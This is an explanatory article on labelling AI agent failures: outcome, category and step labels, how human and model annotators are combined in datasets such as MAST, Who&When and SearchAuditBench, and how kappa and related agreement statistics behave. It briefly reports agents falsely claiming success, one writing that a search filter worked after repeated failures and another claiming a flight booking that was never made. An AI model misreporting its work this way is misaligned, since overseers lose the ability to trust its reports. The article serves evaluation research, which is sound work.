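# Human and LLM consensus as ground truth for labelling AI agent failures

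## What is labelled when an agent fails?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write. A program around the model, called a harness or scaffold, gives it a task. The harness then carries out each action the model requests, such as a click, a search or a line of code, and returns the result, until the model stops or hits a limit. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness records messages, actions, tool outputs and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before each action. This record is called a trace, though many papers call it a trajectory and some call it a transcript.

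*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) represents a web agent's trace as a sequence of page observations, each followed by the agent's reasoning and action, ending with the final page. No entry in that sequence explains a failure. The reasoning can look like an explanation, but the model writes it during the run and it may be false. In one run described in the paper, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The explanation has to come afterwards from an annotator, a person or model that reads the trace and attaches a verdict to it, called a label.

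### One failed run

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle IT requests, personnel matters and internal orders. Its 33 tasks include filtering a list, filling in a form, looking up a fact in a knowledge base and ordering equipment from a catalogue. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a set of public runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. In one of its examples, from WorkArena, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, while the page kept showing "No Results" and the screenshot never changed.

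The public collection contains runs by agents using four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL), so the run is a poor guide to what current agents do. It is a useful example because very little happens in it, yet an annotator can still make three different judgements about it.

**The outcome label** records whether the run succeeded. This run failed, which a script can establish without anyone reading the 27 clicks. Each WorkArena task comes with a validation function. For an order, the function searches the database for one with the right items, amounts and specifications. For a question, it compares the agent's answer with a set of acceptable ones, so "85%" passes where the stored answer is "8.5/10". Anthropic's reason for checking the end state instead of the agent's closing message is that an agent can write that it has booked a flight when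 the database holds no reservation.

A script can check whether an agent finished a task because whoever wrote the task specified the finished state in advance. Nobody listed all the ways the agent could fail to reach it. If an order is missing from the database, the validation function detects only that it is missing, whether the agent searched for the wrong product, pressed the wrong button or never opened the catalogue.

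Even labelling the outcome can take some judgement. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary websites, asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. If an agent names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, the scoring script fails it because the script accepts only those three words. Across five benchmarks, Lù and colleagues found that the official scripts recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successes. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, which implies that some tasks do not meet that standard.

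**The category label** records which failure mode the run shows, meaning a named, recurring way in which agents go wrong. Dong and colleagues labelled the WorkArena run a "feedback-blind no-op", in which the agent repeats an action that changes nothing. Their list also includes the planning loop, which can look identical on the screen. They call the distinction "causal rather than visual". The run is a planning loop if the agent could not come up with any alternative strategy, and a no-op if it had a workable plan but did not register that its click had no effect. To tell them apart, an annotator has to reconstruct the agent's plan from whatever reasoning the trace preserves.

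How much an annotator has to reconstruct depends on how the question is phrased. Lù and colleagues asked their experts whether the agent looped through actions that made no progress towards the goal. For 27 identical clicks, the answer is plainly yes, and the annotator can give it without deciding why the agent kept clicking.

**The step label** records which step made the run fail and, where several agents share the work, which agent took it. The WorkArena run is hard to label this way. The first click was reasonable, so the mistake may be the second click, the third, or whichever later one was no longer a reasonable retry. If the agent had earlier typed a search phrase that matched nothing, the typing would be the step to correct, because the clicks followed from it.

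In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) label the step with the earliest *decisive error* in a failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The annotator therefore has to judge how a run that never took place would have ended.

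*CUARewardBench* (2025), a collection of labelled computer-use runs, defines an incorrect step as one that lowers the probability that the run will succeed. A failed run can therefore contain good steps and a successful run can contain bad ones, and its annotators marked both. Under this definition the 27 clicks could have many step labels, whereas the definition of Zhang and colleagues allows exactly one per run.

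Annotators judge what happened when they label an outcome, what kind of thing happened when they label a category, and what would have happened otherwise when they label a step. In practice these judgements overlap. Dong and colleagues tell annotators to assign the category of the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later symptom is more conspicuous, so every category label also depends on a judgement about steps.

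### Annotators, codebooks and the label that remains

Annotators choose category labels from a taxonomy, the list of available failure modes. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy with three broad branches: reasoning errors, planning and coordination errors, and system execution errors. These branches contain narrower categories, such as misreading a tool's output, drifting from the goal, or hitting a service's rate limit. A taxonomy alone leaves too many cases ambiguous, as the two kinds of repeated clicking show, so a codebook adds definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases.

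An annotator may be a person or a model annotator, which is a language model prompted to label traces. Papers also call a model annotator an LLM judge. In blind labelling, annotators cannot see one another's labels. Adjudication is the process of resolving differences between their labels, either by discussion or by bringing in another reviewer. The consensus label is the single label that results from a vote, a discussion or adjudication.

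Researchers then usually treat the consensus label as ground truth, meaning the correct label, when they score a method or count failures. Lù and colleagues explicitly define ground truth this way. An expert from a team of six answered the questions about each run, the team discussed any disagreements, and the resulting answers became the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues claim a little more, presenting consensus among several annotators as a way to "accurately reach the actual ground truth". In most of these datasets, the ground truth is what a group of careful readers agreed on, although the term suggests a fact that someone has checked.

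Reading traces to label failures is slow. For Who&When, the dataset that accompanies their definition of a decisive error, Zhang and colleagues had three experts in AI agents label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure in total. Part of that time went to checking information outside the trace. For example, if an agent browsed the web and didn't find a fact it needed, the annotator had to visit the same sites to see whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

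The experts were also often unsure. Each marked the labels they had any doubt about, and the share ranged from 15% to 30% across experts. This is not surprising given the guideline, which reads "Allow for some subjectivity, but be prepared to give your reasons". Annotators had to pick an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. When several agents erred, they had to pick the one with the most serious mistake, although the formal definition specifies the earliest decisive one. Every failure in the dataset is therefore labelled with a specific agent and step, even when an expert could not find an agent that was clearly at fault.

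Deshpande and colleagues report a longer time per trace, because their annotators marked every error in a run and not only the one that made it fail. Labelling took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about 110 minutes for a search task and 120 for a software task. The annotators found 841 errors in the 148 traces.

Researchers brought in models as annotators because a model can read thousands of traces in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Writing about graders in general, Anthropic says that human graders offer the best quality but are slow and expensive, while model graders scale well and can handle open-ended material but vary from one run to the next and need calibration against people. Trace length was also an obstacle for models, at least those of early 2025. The search-task traces of Deshpande and colleagues averaged roughly 287,000 tokens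 (the word fragments that models process), and the longest ran to 7.5 million, while GPT-4.1, one of the models they tested, had an input limit of one million.

### What people do with the labels

The most direct use of failure labels is diagnosis. A success rate shows only that an agent fails, while the labels are meant to show developers what to work on. Dong and colleagues attributed 39.3% of the genuine failures in their sample to poor checking and ignored feedback, and 13.9% to clumsy execution such as clicking the wrong control. A team that trusted those figures would focus on getting the agent to look at the screen after it acts. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends using graded traces to compare versions of an agent and catch regressions (things an update has broken).

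The labelling method can also change which model ranks higher. On WebArena, the official scripts gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a success rate of 29.5% and the GPT-4o agent 25.6%. In a study by Lù and colleagues, experts reviewed the same runs and put the rates at 33.3% and 42.3% respectively, reversing the order.

A third group of users builds automatic debuggers, programs that read a failed trace and identify the faulty step or the type of error. Who&When and TRAIL exist mainly to score them. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. The best model on TRAIL got both the location and the category of errors right 11% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the score would still measure how often a program reproduces the annotators' labels. A debugger that found a true cause the annotators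 had missed would lose marks.

Finally, labels are used to build and test verifiers, models that score an agent's work and whose scores can be used to train other models. *CUARewardBench* uses human labels to test verifiers separately on whole runs and on single steps. Errors here do more damage than errors in reported results. If a verifier marks failed runs as successes and a developer trains the next agent on them, that agent learns from the failures as if they were successes. Lù and colleagues raise this risk about the model judges they tested.

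### Reliability and validity

All of these uses require the labels to be valid, meaning correct. Studies can most easily show that labels are reliable, meaning that different annotators assign the same labels. They often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Test scripts are the clearest example of how labels can be reliable without being valid. A script run twice on the same final state returns the same verdict unless the test machinery fails, so its reliability is close to perfect. Yet when Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, they judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In some cases the agent had done what the task asked but the script rejected it; in others the task was impossible as released. Rerunning the scripts would have reproduced these errors. The review found no errors in the sample's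 24 WorkArena verdicts, so the problem varies considerably between benchmarks. The 15.3% figure itself rests on labels that people and models gave after reading the traces, and the validity of those labels is also open to question.

Annotators can end up in the same position as the script. Suppose ten of them see the 27 clicks, skip the agent's written reasoning, and all choose "feedback-blind no-op". If the reasoning showed that the agent had run out of ideas, the run would count as a planning loop under the codebook's rule, and all ten would be wrong despite agreeing.

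Low reliability is evidence against validity, because if two annotators name different steps as the single decisive error, at least one of them is mistaken. High reliability removes only that objection. A second set of labels is enough to measure reliability, but measuring validity requires evidence other than another reading of the same trace, such as a rerun of the task with the suspect step corrected.

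## How are human and model labels combined?

Three experts took about 84 hours to label all 184 failures in Who&When by hand. Datasets built for training are larger. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to rank the steps of a failed trace so that the root-cause step comes first, with a collection of 1,496 failed traces. The root cause is the earliest decisive error, as Zhang and colleagues define it. At the Who&When experts' pace, labelling 1,496 traces by hand would take almost 700 hours. The labels also need to be accurate, because a program trained on them learns their mistakes.

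Model annotators make collections of that size affordable. The quality of the resulting labels depends on whether humans or models label first, whether either sees the other's labels before deciding, and whose label is final.

### People write the codebook and a model applies it

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which several agents share a task. In two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents take roles in a software company, such as programmer and reviewer. There was no standard list of the ways such systems fail, so six experts began by reading 150 traces from five systems working on programming and mathematics problems.

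The experts followed grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. They described each failure in their own words, compared it with earlier ones, and sorted the descriptions into draft failure modes, stopping when further traces yielded nothing new. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this, which is not much time for 150 traces averaging over 15,000 lines. If every expert read all the traces, they spent about eight minutes on each. If the six experts divided the traces among themselves, they had about 48 minutes for each, but only one person read it.

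Turning the draft into a codebook took longer than the method's outline suggests, because several failure modes can apply to the same trace. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone service knew what format a username had to take and did not pass it on. The supervising agent did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues label this "information withholding", but their list also has modes for failing to ask for clarification and for repeating steps, both of which happened in this trace. An annotator can mark several modes at once, but two annotators will mark the same ones only if they agree on the boundaries between modes.

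To fix the boundaries, three annotators independently labelled five randomly chosen traces, then met to resolve their disagreements. The team then revised the taxonomy, rewording definitions and adding, merging or deleting modes. They did this three times, with new traces each time, and spent about ten hours on the discussions. The result, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults of system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds.

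A kappa of 0.88 is good evidence that three people can come to share a codebook, but weak evidence that a fourth person given the finished codebook would agree with them. With 14 modes and five traces, each annotator made only 70 yes-or-no decisions per round. The annotators had also just spent hours negotiating the definitions, and the traces came from the same collection that was used to develop the taxonomy.

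Cemri and colleagues next gave the codebook to a model, OpenAI's o1, in a prompt that contained the trace, the definitions and a few human-labelled examples. Adding the examples raised o1's kappa against the human labels from 0.58 to 0.77. With them, o1 matched people on 94% of decisions, but this figure overstates how well they agree because most failure modes are absent from most traces. o1 missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked 17% of the failures that it reported. The test was small because it used traces held back from the agreement studies, which cover only 21 human-labelled traces in the released data.

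They then had o1 label all 1,642 traces in the dataset, at an average cost of $1.80 each. The cost rose with trace length, from $0.37 for AppWorld, which operates simulated everyday apps, to $4.14 for OpenManus, a general-purpose system.

Cemri and colleagues give two counts of how many of the 1,642 traces people labelled. Their dataset overview marks 210 traces as human-annotated, 30 from each of seven systems, but they also describe a human-labelled release of 21 traces, each annotated by three experts. The two counts probably refer to different work. The five systems from the first reading account for 150 of the 210, which matches the 150 traces that the experts read while developing the taxonomy. Describing failures in free text helps build a codebook, but it differs from applying the finished one. People labelled 12.8% of the traces by the larger count, while the smaller count, in which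 several people independently applied the codebook, covers 1.3%.

People labelled outcomes in more traces than they labelled categories. They checked whether the task succeeded in the same 210 traces and in 732 others, which together make up 57% of the dataset. The project's web page, *MAST* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), offers the model-labelled and human-labelled traces as separate files, so users can at least keep the two kinds of category label apart.

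A third agreement figure, 0.79, comes from an additional round of human labelling, according to Cemri and colleagues' account of how they built the dataset. In that round, people applied the finished taxonomy to traces from two systems and two benchmarks that had not been used to build it. The paper's introduction is less clear about who did the labelling. It mentions 0.79 directly after the model's 0.77, so a reader could easily mistake it for the model's score on unfamiliar material.

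On that reading, human agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.79 once the traces were unfamiliar and the team no longer revised the definitions, so the lower number is the better guide to how MAST performs in use. The model's 0.77 comes from the agreement studies used to build the codebook, and the 0.79 does not measure how well the model labels a system the team had not seen.

This matters because most of the findings depend on the model labels. Cemri and colleagues compare MetaGPT with ChatDev on 100 programming tasks and find 60–68% fewer failures of system design and agent coordination in MetaGPT, but 1.56 times as many failures of verification. No person labelled failure modes in any of those traces. A single annotator with fixed instructions applies the same reading to both systems, so an error that inflated both counts equally would not affect the comparison, but an error that depended on how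 each system writes its messages would distort it. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between some pairs of modes, and warn that an automated annotator may conflate modes with similar symptoms.

### Models label first and people check

Dong and colleagues reversed the order in their audit of computer-use runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. They wrote the codebook by adapting MAST to a single agent, dropping the failure modes that need several agents and adding others, such as clicking the wrong control. They took 158 public runs, used eight to calibrate the codebook, and analysed the other 150.

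Each run was first labelled according to whether the benchmark had correctly marked it as a failure. The four labels were genuine failure, false negative (the agent had done the task but the script rejected it), broken task, and too little evidence to decide. Only genuine failures were then assigned one of nine categories. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs from the same codebook, reasoning, actions and screenshots, without seeing each other's output.

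The models disagreed on 74 of the 150 runs. In 11 of these, they gave different verdicts on whether the agent had failed, so their verdicts matched on 92.7% of all runs. In the other 63, they gave the same verdict but chose different categories.

Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 disputed runs and a sample of 30 from the 76 on which the models agreed. Neither group saw the other's labels or the models' labels. If the groups agreed, their label became final; otherwise, Dong and colleagues took a majority vote. Two groups that disagree cannot form a majority, so the vote presumably included the models' labels, which would have let a model decide between two human readings. Nobody checked the remaining 46 runs, which kept the label the two models had agreed on.

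Under the combined labels, 23 of the 150 FAIL verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false negatives and seven came from broken tasks. Another five runs remained unclear. The error rate was 21.7% for WebArena and for AssistantBench (questions an agent answers on the open web), 17.5% for OSWorld (desktop computer tasks), 13.0% for VisualWebArena and zero for WorkArena. Each benchmark other than OSWorld had only 23 or 24 runs, so changing one or two labels would change its rate noticeably.

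The errors had different sources. WebArena's script marked an agent's correct list of five book recommendations from a forum as a failure. AssistantBench sent agents to search engines that were down or required a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

Planning errors made up 35.2% of the 122 genuine failures, second only to poor checking and ignored feedback. The most common single category was repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect (36 runs). Eight runs (6.6%) were still ambiguous after the labels were combined, and six (4.9%) did not fit the taxonomy.

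The agreement figures are harder to reconcile with a single true label for each run:

| Pair of annotators | Runs | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models, on the verdict | 150 | 0.71 | 92.7% |
| The two models, on the category | 150 | 0.41 | not given |
| The two human groups | 104 | 0.59 | 85.6% |
| A human group and a model | 104 | 0.19 to 0.32 | 76.0% to 81.7% |

Dong and colleagues caution that the 104 reviewed runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement is lower there than it would be in a random sample. They do not specify whether the human figures concern the verdict or the category. Neither point explains the gap between the last two rows, which describe the same 104 runs. People agreed with each other considerably better than they agreed with either model. If those rows concern the verdict, the models also agreed with each other better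 than with people. All 11 of the models' disagreements over the verdict were in the reviewed set, so they matched on 93 of the 104 runs, or 89%.

The wrong-verdict rate depended heavily on the annotator. Across the 104 runs, it would have been 7.7% (8 runs) based on Claude Sonnet's labels, 13.5% (14 runs) based on GPT-5.5's, and 13.5% (14 runs) and 20.2% (21 runs) based on those of the two human groups. GPT-5.5 and the first human group probably didn't pick the same 14 runs, since kappa between people and models was no higher than 0.32. The published interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts for the chance of having drawn a different sample of runs, but not for the choice of annotators.

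The labels also depended on the evidence the models saw. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. The number of false negatives detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet, and kappa between the two models fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Without the screenshots, the models more often left the script's wrong verdicts uncorrected, so the change was not just added noise.

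Dong and colleagues do not report how often the human groups overturned a label on which both models had agreed, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the 46 unchecked labels. The 30 sampled runs were meant to measure that rate. If people overturned none of the 30, the error rate could still be as high as roughly 10%, or four or five of the 46. If they overturned several, the models' agreement was a poor reason to skip human review.

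Another arrangement reduces human review by omitting this sample. A panel of models votes, any label with enough votes stands, and people review only the traces on which the panel splits. In the audit, that rule would have sent people 74 runs instead of 104, or only 11 if the team had needed just the verdict. The reduction is attractive for a training set of a thousand traces or more, but nobody checks the labels that won the vote. The amount of human review also depends on how much the models disagree. If a team replaced one model with a closely related version of another on the panel, there would be fewer disagreements and people would review fewer traces, whether or not the labels had improved.

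Voting works less well for some labels than for others. Two models choosing among four verdicts will often agree by chance. A match on the exact root-cause step is less likely to be chance, because the models can choose any action in the trace. But three models can find the same mistake and name three neighbouring steps, leaving no majority. The team then has to decide whether adjacent steps count as agreement. People review these traces only if adjacent steps don't count, so teams with different rules could end up with different datasets from the same model votes.

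### A person looks at every record

The remaining two arrangements keep a person involved throughout. In one, the person edits a model's proposal, and in the other, the person is one of two coders.

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed traces from agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. The average trace has 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, three quarters of which are text returned by the tools. To reduce the reading to a manageable amount, a model first marks regions where the critical error may be and gives its reasons. An annotator then verifies, corrects or discards the model's proposal and decides the final label. The annotators were four members of the team, each with over a year of research experience on agents.

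A person makes the final decision on every label, which is not the case in MAST or the audit. However, the person sees the model's proposal first, and a plausible rationale can anchor their judgement to it. Some model errors are also easier to catch than others. An annotator can check a marked region by reading it and its surroundings, but finding that the real error is outside the marked regions takes as much reading as working without the model, which was brought in to reduce that reading.

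Only one of the four annotators labelled each trace. The labels may be accurate, but they can't be used to estimate how often another expert would have chosen differently. To account for part of this uncertainty, Liang and colleagues have the annotator record a tolerance span as well as the critical step. The span is the smallest stretch of the trace in which every decision would be an acceptable answer. Programs receive a strict score for choosing the exact step and a loose score for choosing any step in the span. Liang and colleagues' auditing program, running on GPT-5.5, scores 44.9% on the strict measure and 58.7% on the loose one. The difference of about 14 points comes from cases where the program chose a step that the annotator had marked as acceptable but not as the best answer.

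Liang and colleagues define a critical step less strictly than Zhang and colleagues do in Who&When. Correcting the step has to make a right answer attainable if the agent then searches competently, but it does not have to guarantee success. Liang and colleagues also left out any failure whose critical error the annotators could not identify and justify from the trace alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues told their experts to name a culprit even when none stood out. The exclusion probably makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also limits the reported distribution to failures that annotators could explain. In that distribution, 27.2% of failures come from mishandling candidate answers, and 45.9% of critical errors occur in the last third of the trace.

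In the auditing program, one model examines the trace under three different instructions: freely, backwards from the parts of the question that the evidence never answered, and forwards through the decisions in order. The same model, given an adjudicating prompt, then compares the three reports against extracts from the trace. Agreement counts as a signal, but a minority report can win if the messages it cites support it. This is closer than a vote count to how a careful human panel discusses a case, although all three reports come from the same model and may share its blind spots. The program gets the step, the root cause and the proposed repair all right in 32.3% of cases, against 26.6% for the best existing method. When Liang and colleagues resumed one agent's failed runs with the suggested repairs, 17.4% of them succeeded, a result that does not depend on anyone's reading of the trace.

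Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) used a person and a model as the two coders in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They coded 1,196 failures described in GitHub issues and pull requests, where developers report and fix bugs, and 397 taken from research papers. For each failure, the coders recorded whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible, which of 65 types it belonged to, at what stage of the work it arose, and which capability of the agent it involved.

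Before either coder began, Li and colleagues had a language model split the GitHub discussion threads into single faults, because one thread can describe several. The prompt did not include the taxonomy, which kept the model from splitting the text to fit the categories. People then checked the boundaries and merged repeated descriptions of the same event. This splitting and merging affects the number of failures in a dataset as much as the labels do.

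The human coder had five years of professional experience in software engineering. Li and colleagues had the model, DeepSeek-V3.1, code the data three times at temperature zero, which makes its output as repeatable as possible, and kept the majority answer. Majority voting can correct an occasional slip but not a misunderstanding of the codebook, which would recur in all three runs. After computing agreement between the coders, the team reviewed the disagreements against the original text and the boundary rules, and used the settled labels in its statistics. For the records from research papers, however, the team warns that the counts of who was responsible include some auxiliary labels and are not fully human-adjudicated. Automatic matching and a language model had also supplied candidate labels, so the human coder may have had suggestions to start from.

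Li and colleagues call the agreement between these two coders human–LLM agreement rather than inter-rater reliability, the usual term for agreement between people. They measured inter-rater reliability separately by having people independently label 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers. On the GitHub failures, kappa ranged from 0.65 for the type of failure to 0.71 for who was responsible. On the failures from papers, it ranged from 0.61 for the stage to 0.79 for who was responsible. In a pilot, before the team clarified its boundary cases, agreement was about 0.3 to 0.4.

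These values are lower than the 0.88 for MAST, but the tasks differ too much to rank the results. Choosing one type out of 65 leaves more room for disagreement than deciding whether each of 14 modes is present, and the longer list records distinctions that the shorter one cannot. Li and colleagues' mapping places 63% of their GitHub failures in types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of those failures involve external services and infrastructure, which MAST was not meant to cover. A team can raise its kappa by shortening the list, but the labels will be less informative.

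### How much of each dataset a person saw

The share of labels that a person saw can be very different from the share that two people gave independently. Each trace in SearchAuditBench, the dataset behind SearchAuditor, has one human annotator. The computer-use audit has less human coverage, but two people read everything covered. The percentages below are calculated from each team's reported counts. The upper figure for MAST includes all 210 traces marked as human-annotated, taking that marking as correct.

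| Dataset | Who labels first | Whose word is final | Labelled or checked by a person | Labelled independently by two or more people or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST-Data, Cemri and colleagues | o1, from a codebook written by people | o1 | At most 210 of 1,642 (12.8%) | 21 (1.3%) |
| Computer-use audit, Dong and colleagues | Two models | Two human groups if they agree, otherwise a majority vote; the models for unreviewed runs | 104 of 150 (69.3%) | 104 (69.3%) |
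| SearchAuditBench, Liang and colleagues | A model, as a proposal | One annotator | 1,243 of 1,243 (100%) | None; one annotator per trace |
| GitHub failures, Li and colleagues | One person and one model | Review of disagreements against the source text | 1,196 of 1,196 (100%) | 150 (12.5%) |

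## How is agreement measured?

When two annotators label the same traces independently, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of traces on which their labels match. This share is called raw or percent agreement, and its symbol in formulas is Po, for observed agreement. If they label 100 traces and match on 94, Po is 0.94.

Raw agreement works reasonably well for a failure mode that occurs in about half of the traces, but it is misleading when the mode is rare. Suppose a careful annotator finds a failure mode in 3 of 100 traces, and a second annotator answers "no" for all 100 without reading them. They still agree on 97 traces. The same effect inflated o1's 94% match with the human labels in MAST.

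Measuring agreement on "yes" and "no" separately reveals the problem with the second annotator's labels. Positive agreement is twice the number of traces that both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. Here it is 0, because the annotators have no flags in common. Negative agreement uses the same formula for "no" labels. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows that raw agreement is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of "yes" and "no" among all the labels. Raw agreement is therefore close to negative agreement when flags are rare.

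### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who ignored the traces would still match on some of them by luck, and on more of them if both usually gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes that share:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the expected agreement, or how often the annotators would match if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rates of "yes" and "no". The numerator is the agreement above that level, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above it. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

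Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, provides a real table to work from. A model and native speakers judged whether each of 142 wrong answers to maths problems showed a particular reasoning failure:

| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Model: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The labels match on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so Po is 0.507. The model labelled 94 answers yes (0.662) and the humans labelled 52 yes (0.366). If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would have labelled 0.662 × 0.366 = 0.242 of the answers yes and 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.214 no. Pe is the sum, 0.457. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093 with unrounded figures.

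Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret as a comparison between observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance. The model and the humans disagreed on 49.3% of the answers. If they had assigned the same labels at the same rates but at random, they would have disagreed on 54.3%, so they disagreed 91% as often as expected by chance.

The totals also limit how high kappa could be. The model gave 42 more yes answers than the humans did, so they had to disagree on at least 42 answers. Even if every human yes had matched a model yes, kappa would have been only 0.46. A low kappa can come from annotators picking out different cases, from one of them saying yes more readily, or from both, and readers need the table to tell which.

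### More annotators and missing labels

Cohen's formula uses a separate rate of "yes" for each annotator, while an older coefficient, Scott's pi, uses a single rate calculated from all the labels. In the table above, 146 of the 284 labels are "yes", so Pe rises to 0.500 under Scott's formula and pi is only 0.013. Cohen's kappa is higher because its expected agreement already allows for the gap between the annotators' rates of 66% and 37%, which Scott's formula counts as disagreement. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend treating a difference between the two coefficients as a sign that the annotators have different rates.

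Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's formula to three or more annotators, such as the three experts of Who&When. For each trace, a researcher divides the number of pairs of annotators who agree by the total number of pairs, then averages the results over all traces. If two annotators say yes and the third says no, one of the three pairs agrees, and the trace contributes 0.33. At least two of three people answering yes or no must agree, so the average, Po, can never fall below one third. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives a formula for this minimum with any number of annotators. Strongly negative values of kappa are therefore often impossible with more than two annotators.

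Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing, for example when annotators read different but overlapping parts of a collection. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The calculation skips missing labels. Filling them in with "no" would be a mistake, because "no" means that an annotator looked and found nothing. With two annotators and no missing labels, alpha differs from Scott's pi only by a small correction for sample size. Alpha is 0.017 on the 142 answers.

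Alpha is also useful for step labels and for traces that show several failure modes, because the researcher can define how far apart two labels are. A near miss then counts as less disagreement than a complete mismatch.

### When a failure mode is rare

Kappa can be close to zero even when raw agreement is very high. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and it happens when one answer is much more common than the other. In the invented example below, annotators A and B label 100 traces for three failure modes and disagree on six traces for each mode.

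| | Common mode | Rare mode, one shared flag | Rare mode, no shared flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A says yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B says yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both say no | 47 | 93 | 94 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Positive agreement | 94% | 25% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

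In the first column, each annotator says yes to half the traces, so Pe is 0.50. Agreement can exceed chance by up to 0.50, and six disagreements reduce that margin only slightly. In the second column, each annotator says yes to only 4% of the traces, so Pe is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923. Agreement can then exceed chance by at most 0.077, and the same six disagreements remove most of that margin.

Researchers often use two other coefficients in this situation. One is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), which fixes Pe at 0.5 for a yes-or-no label, as if both annotators tossed a fair coin. It then simplifies to 2Po − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulation, gives Pe as 1/k for a label with k categories.

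Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement, Pe, as 2p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no label, where p is the share of "yes" among all the labels. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, this term cannot exceed 0.5. It also shrinks towards zero as the failure mode gets rarer, whereas Cohen's Pe grows towards 1. On Beesetty's 142 answers, where neither label dominates, PABAK is 0.014 and AC1 is 0.015, so skewed frequencies do not explain the low kappa.

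One practical argument for AC1 is that it varied less from sample to sample than kappa in simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner, which helps when a sample is small and the labels are lopsided. But in their own simulations, when annotators drew labels independently at random, with "yes" 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while the version of kappa with a shared rate stayed at zero. An AC1 of 0.5 can therefore come from annotators whose labels have nothing to do with the traces.

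The last column of the invented table shows this more starkly, with an AC1 of 0.94 even though annotators A and B never flagged the same trace. If the labels are meant to find failures, kappa's low value is the more useful warning, and calling it a paradox is slightly misleading. A high AC1 is easier to defend when the job includes confirming that something is absent. Menzner and Leidner give the example of an engineer working through an aircraft-maintenance checklist on which nearly every box should stay empty. Annotators who checked each trace for each failure mode are in a similar position, but annotators who skimmed the trace and ticked whatever stood out are not, although their labels would look the same.

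Kappa stops being informative when one annotator gives every item the same label. If the other annotator uses both labels, Po and Pe are equal and kappa is exactly 0, however often the two match. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. The second value cannot come from the formula, because complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, or an undefined kappa (zero divided by zero) if every label is identical.

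### Rare violations by coding agents

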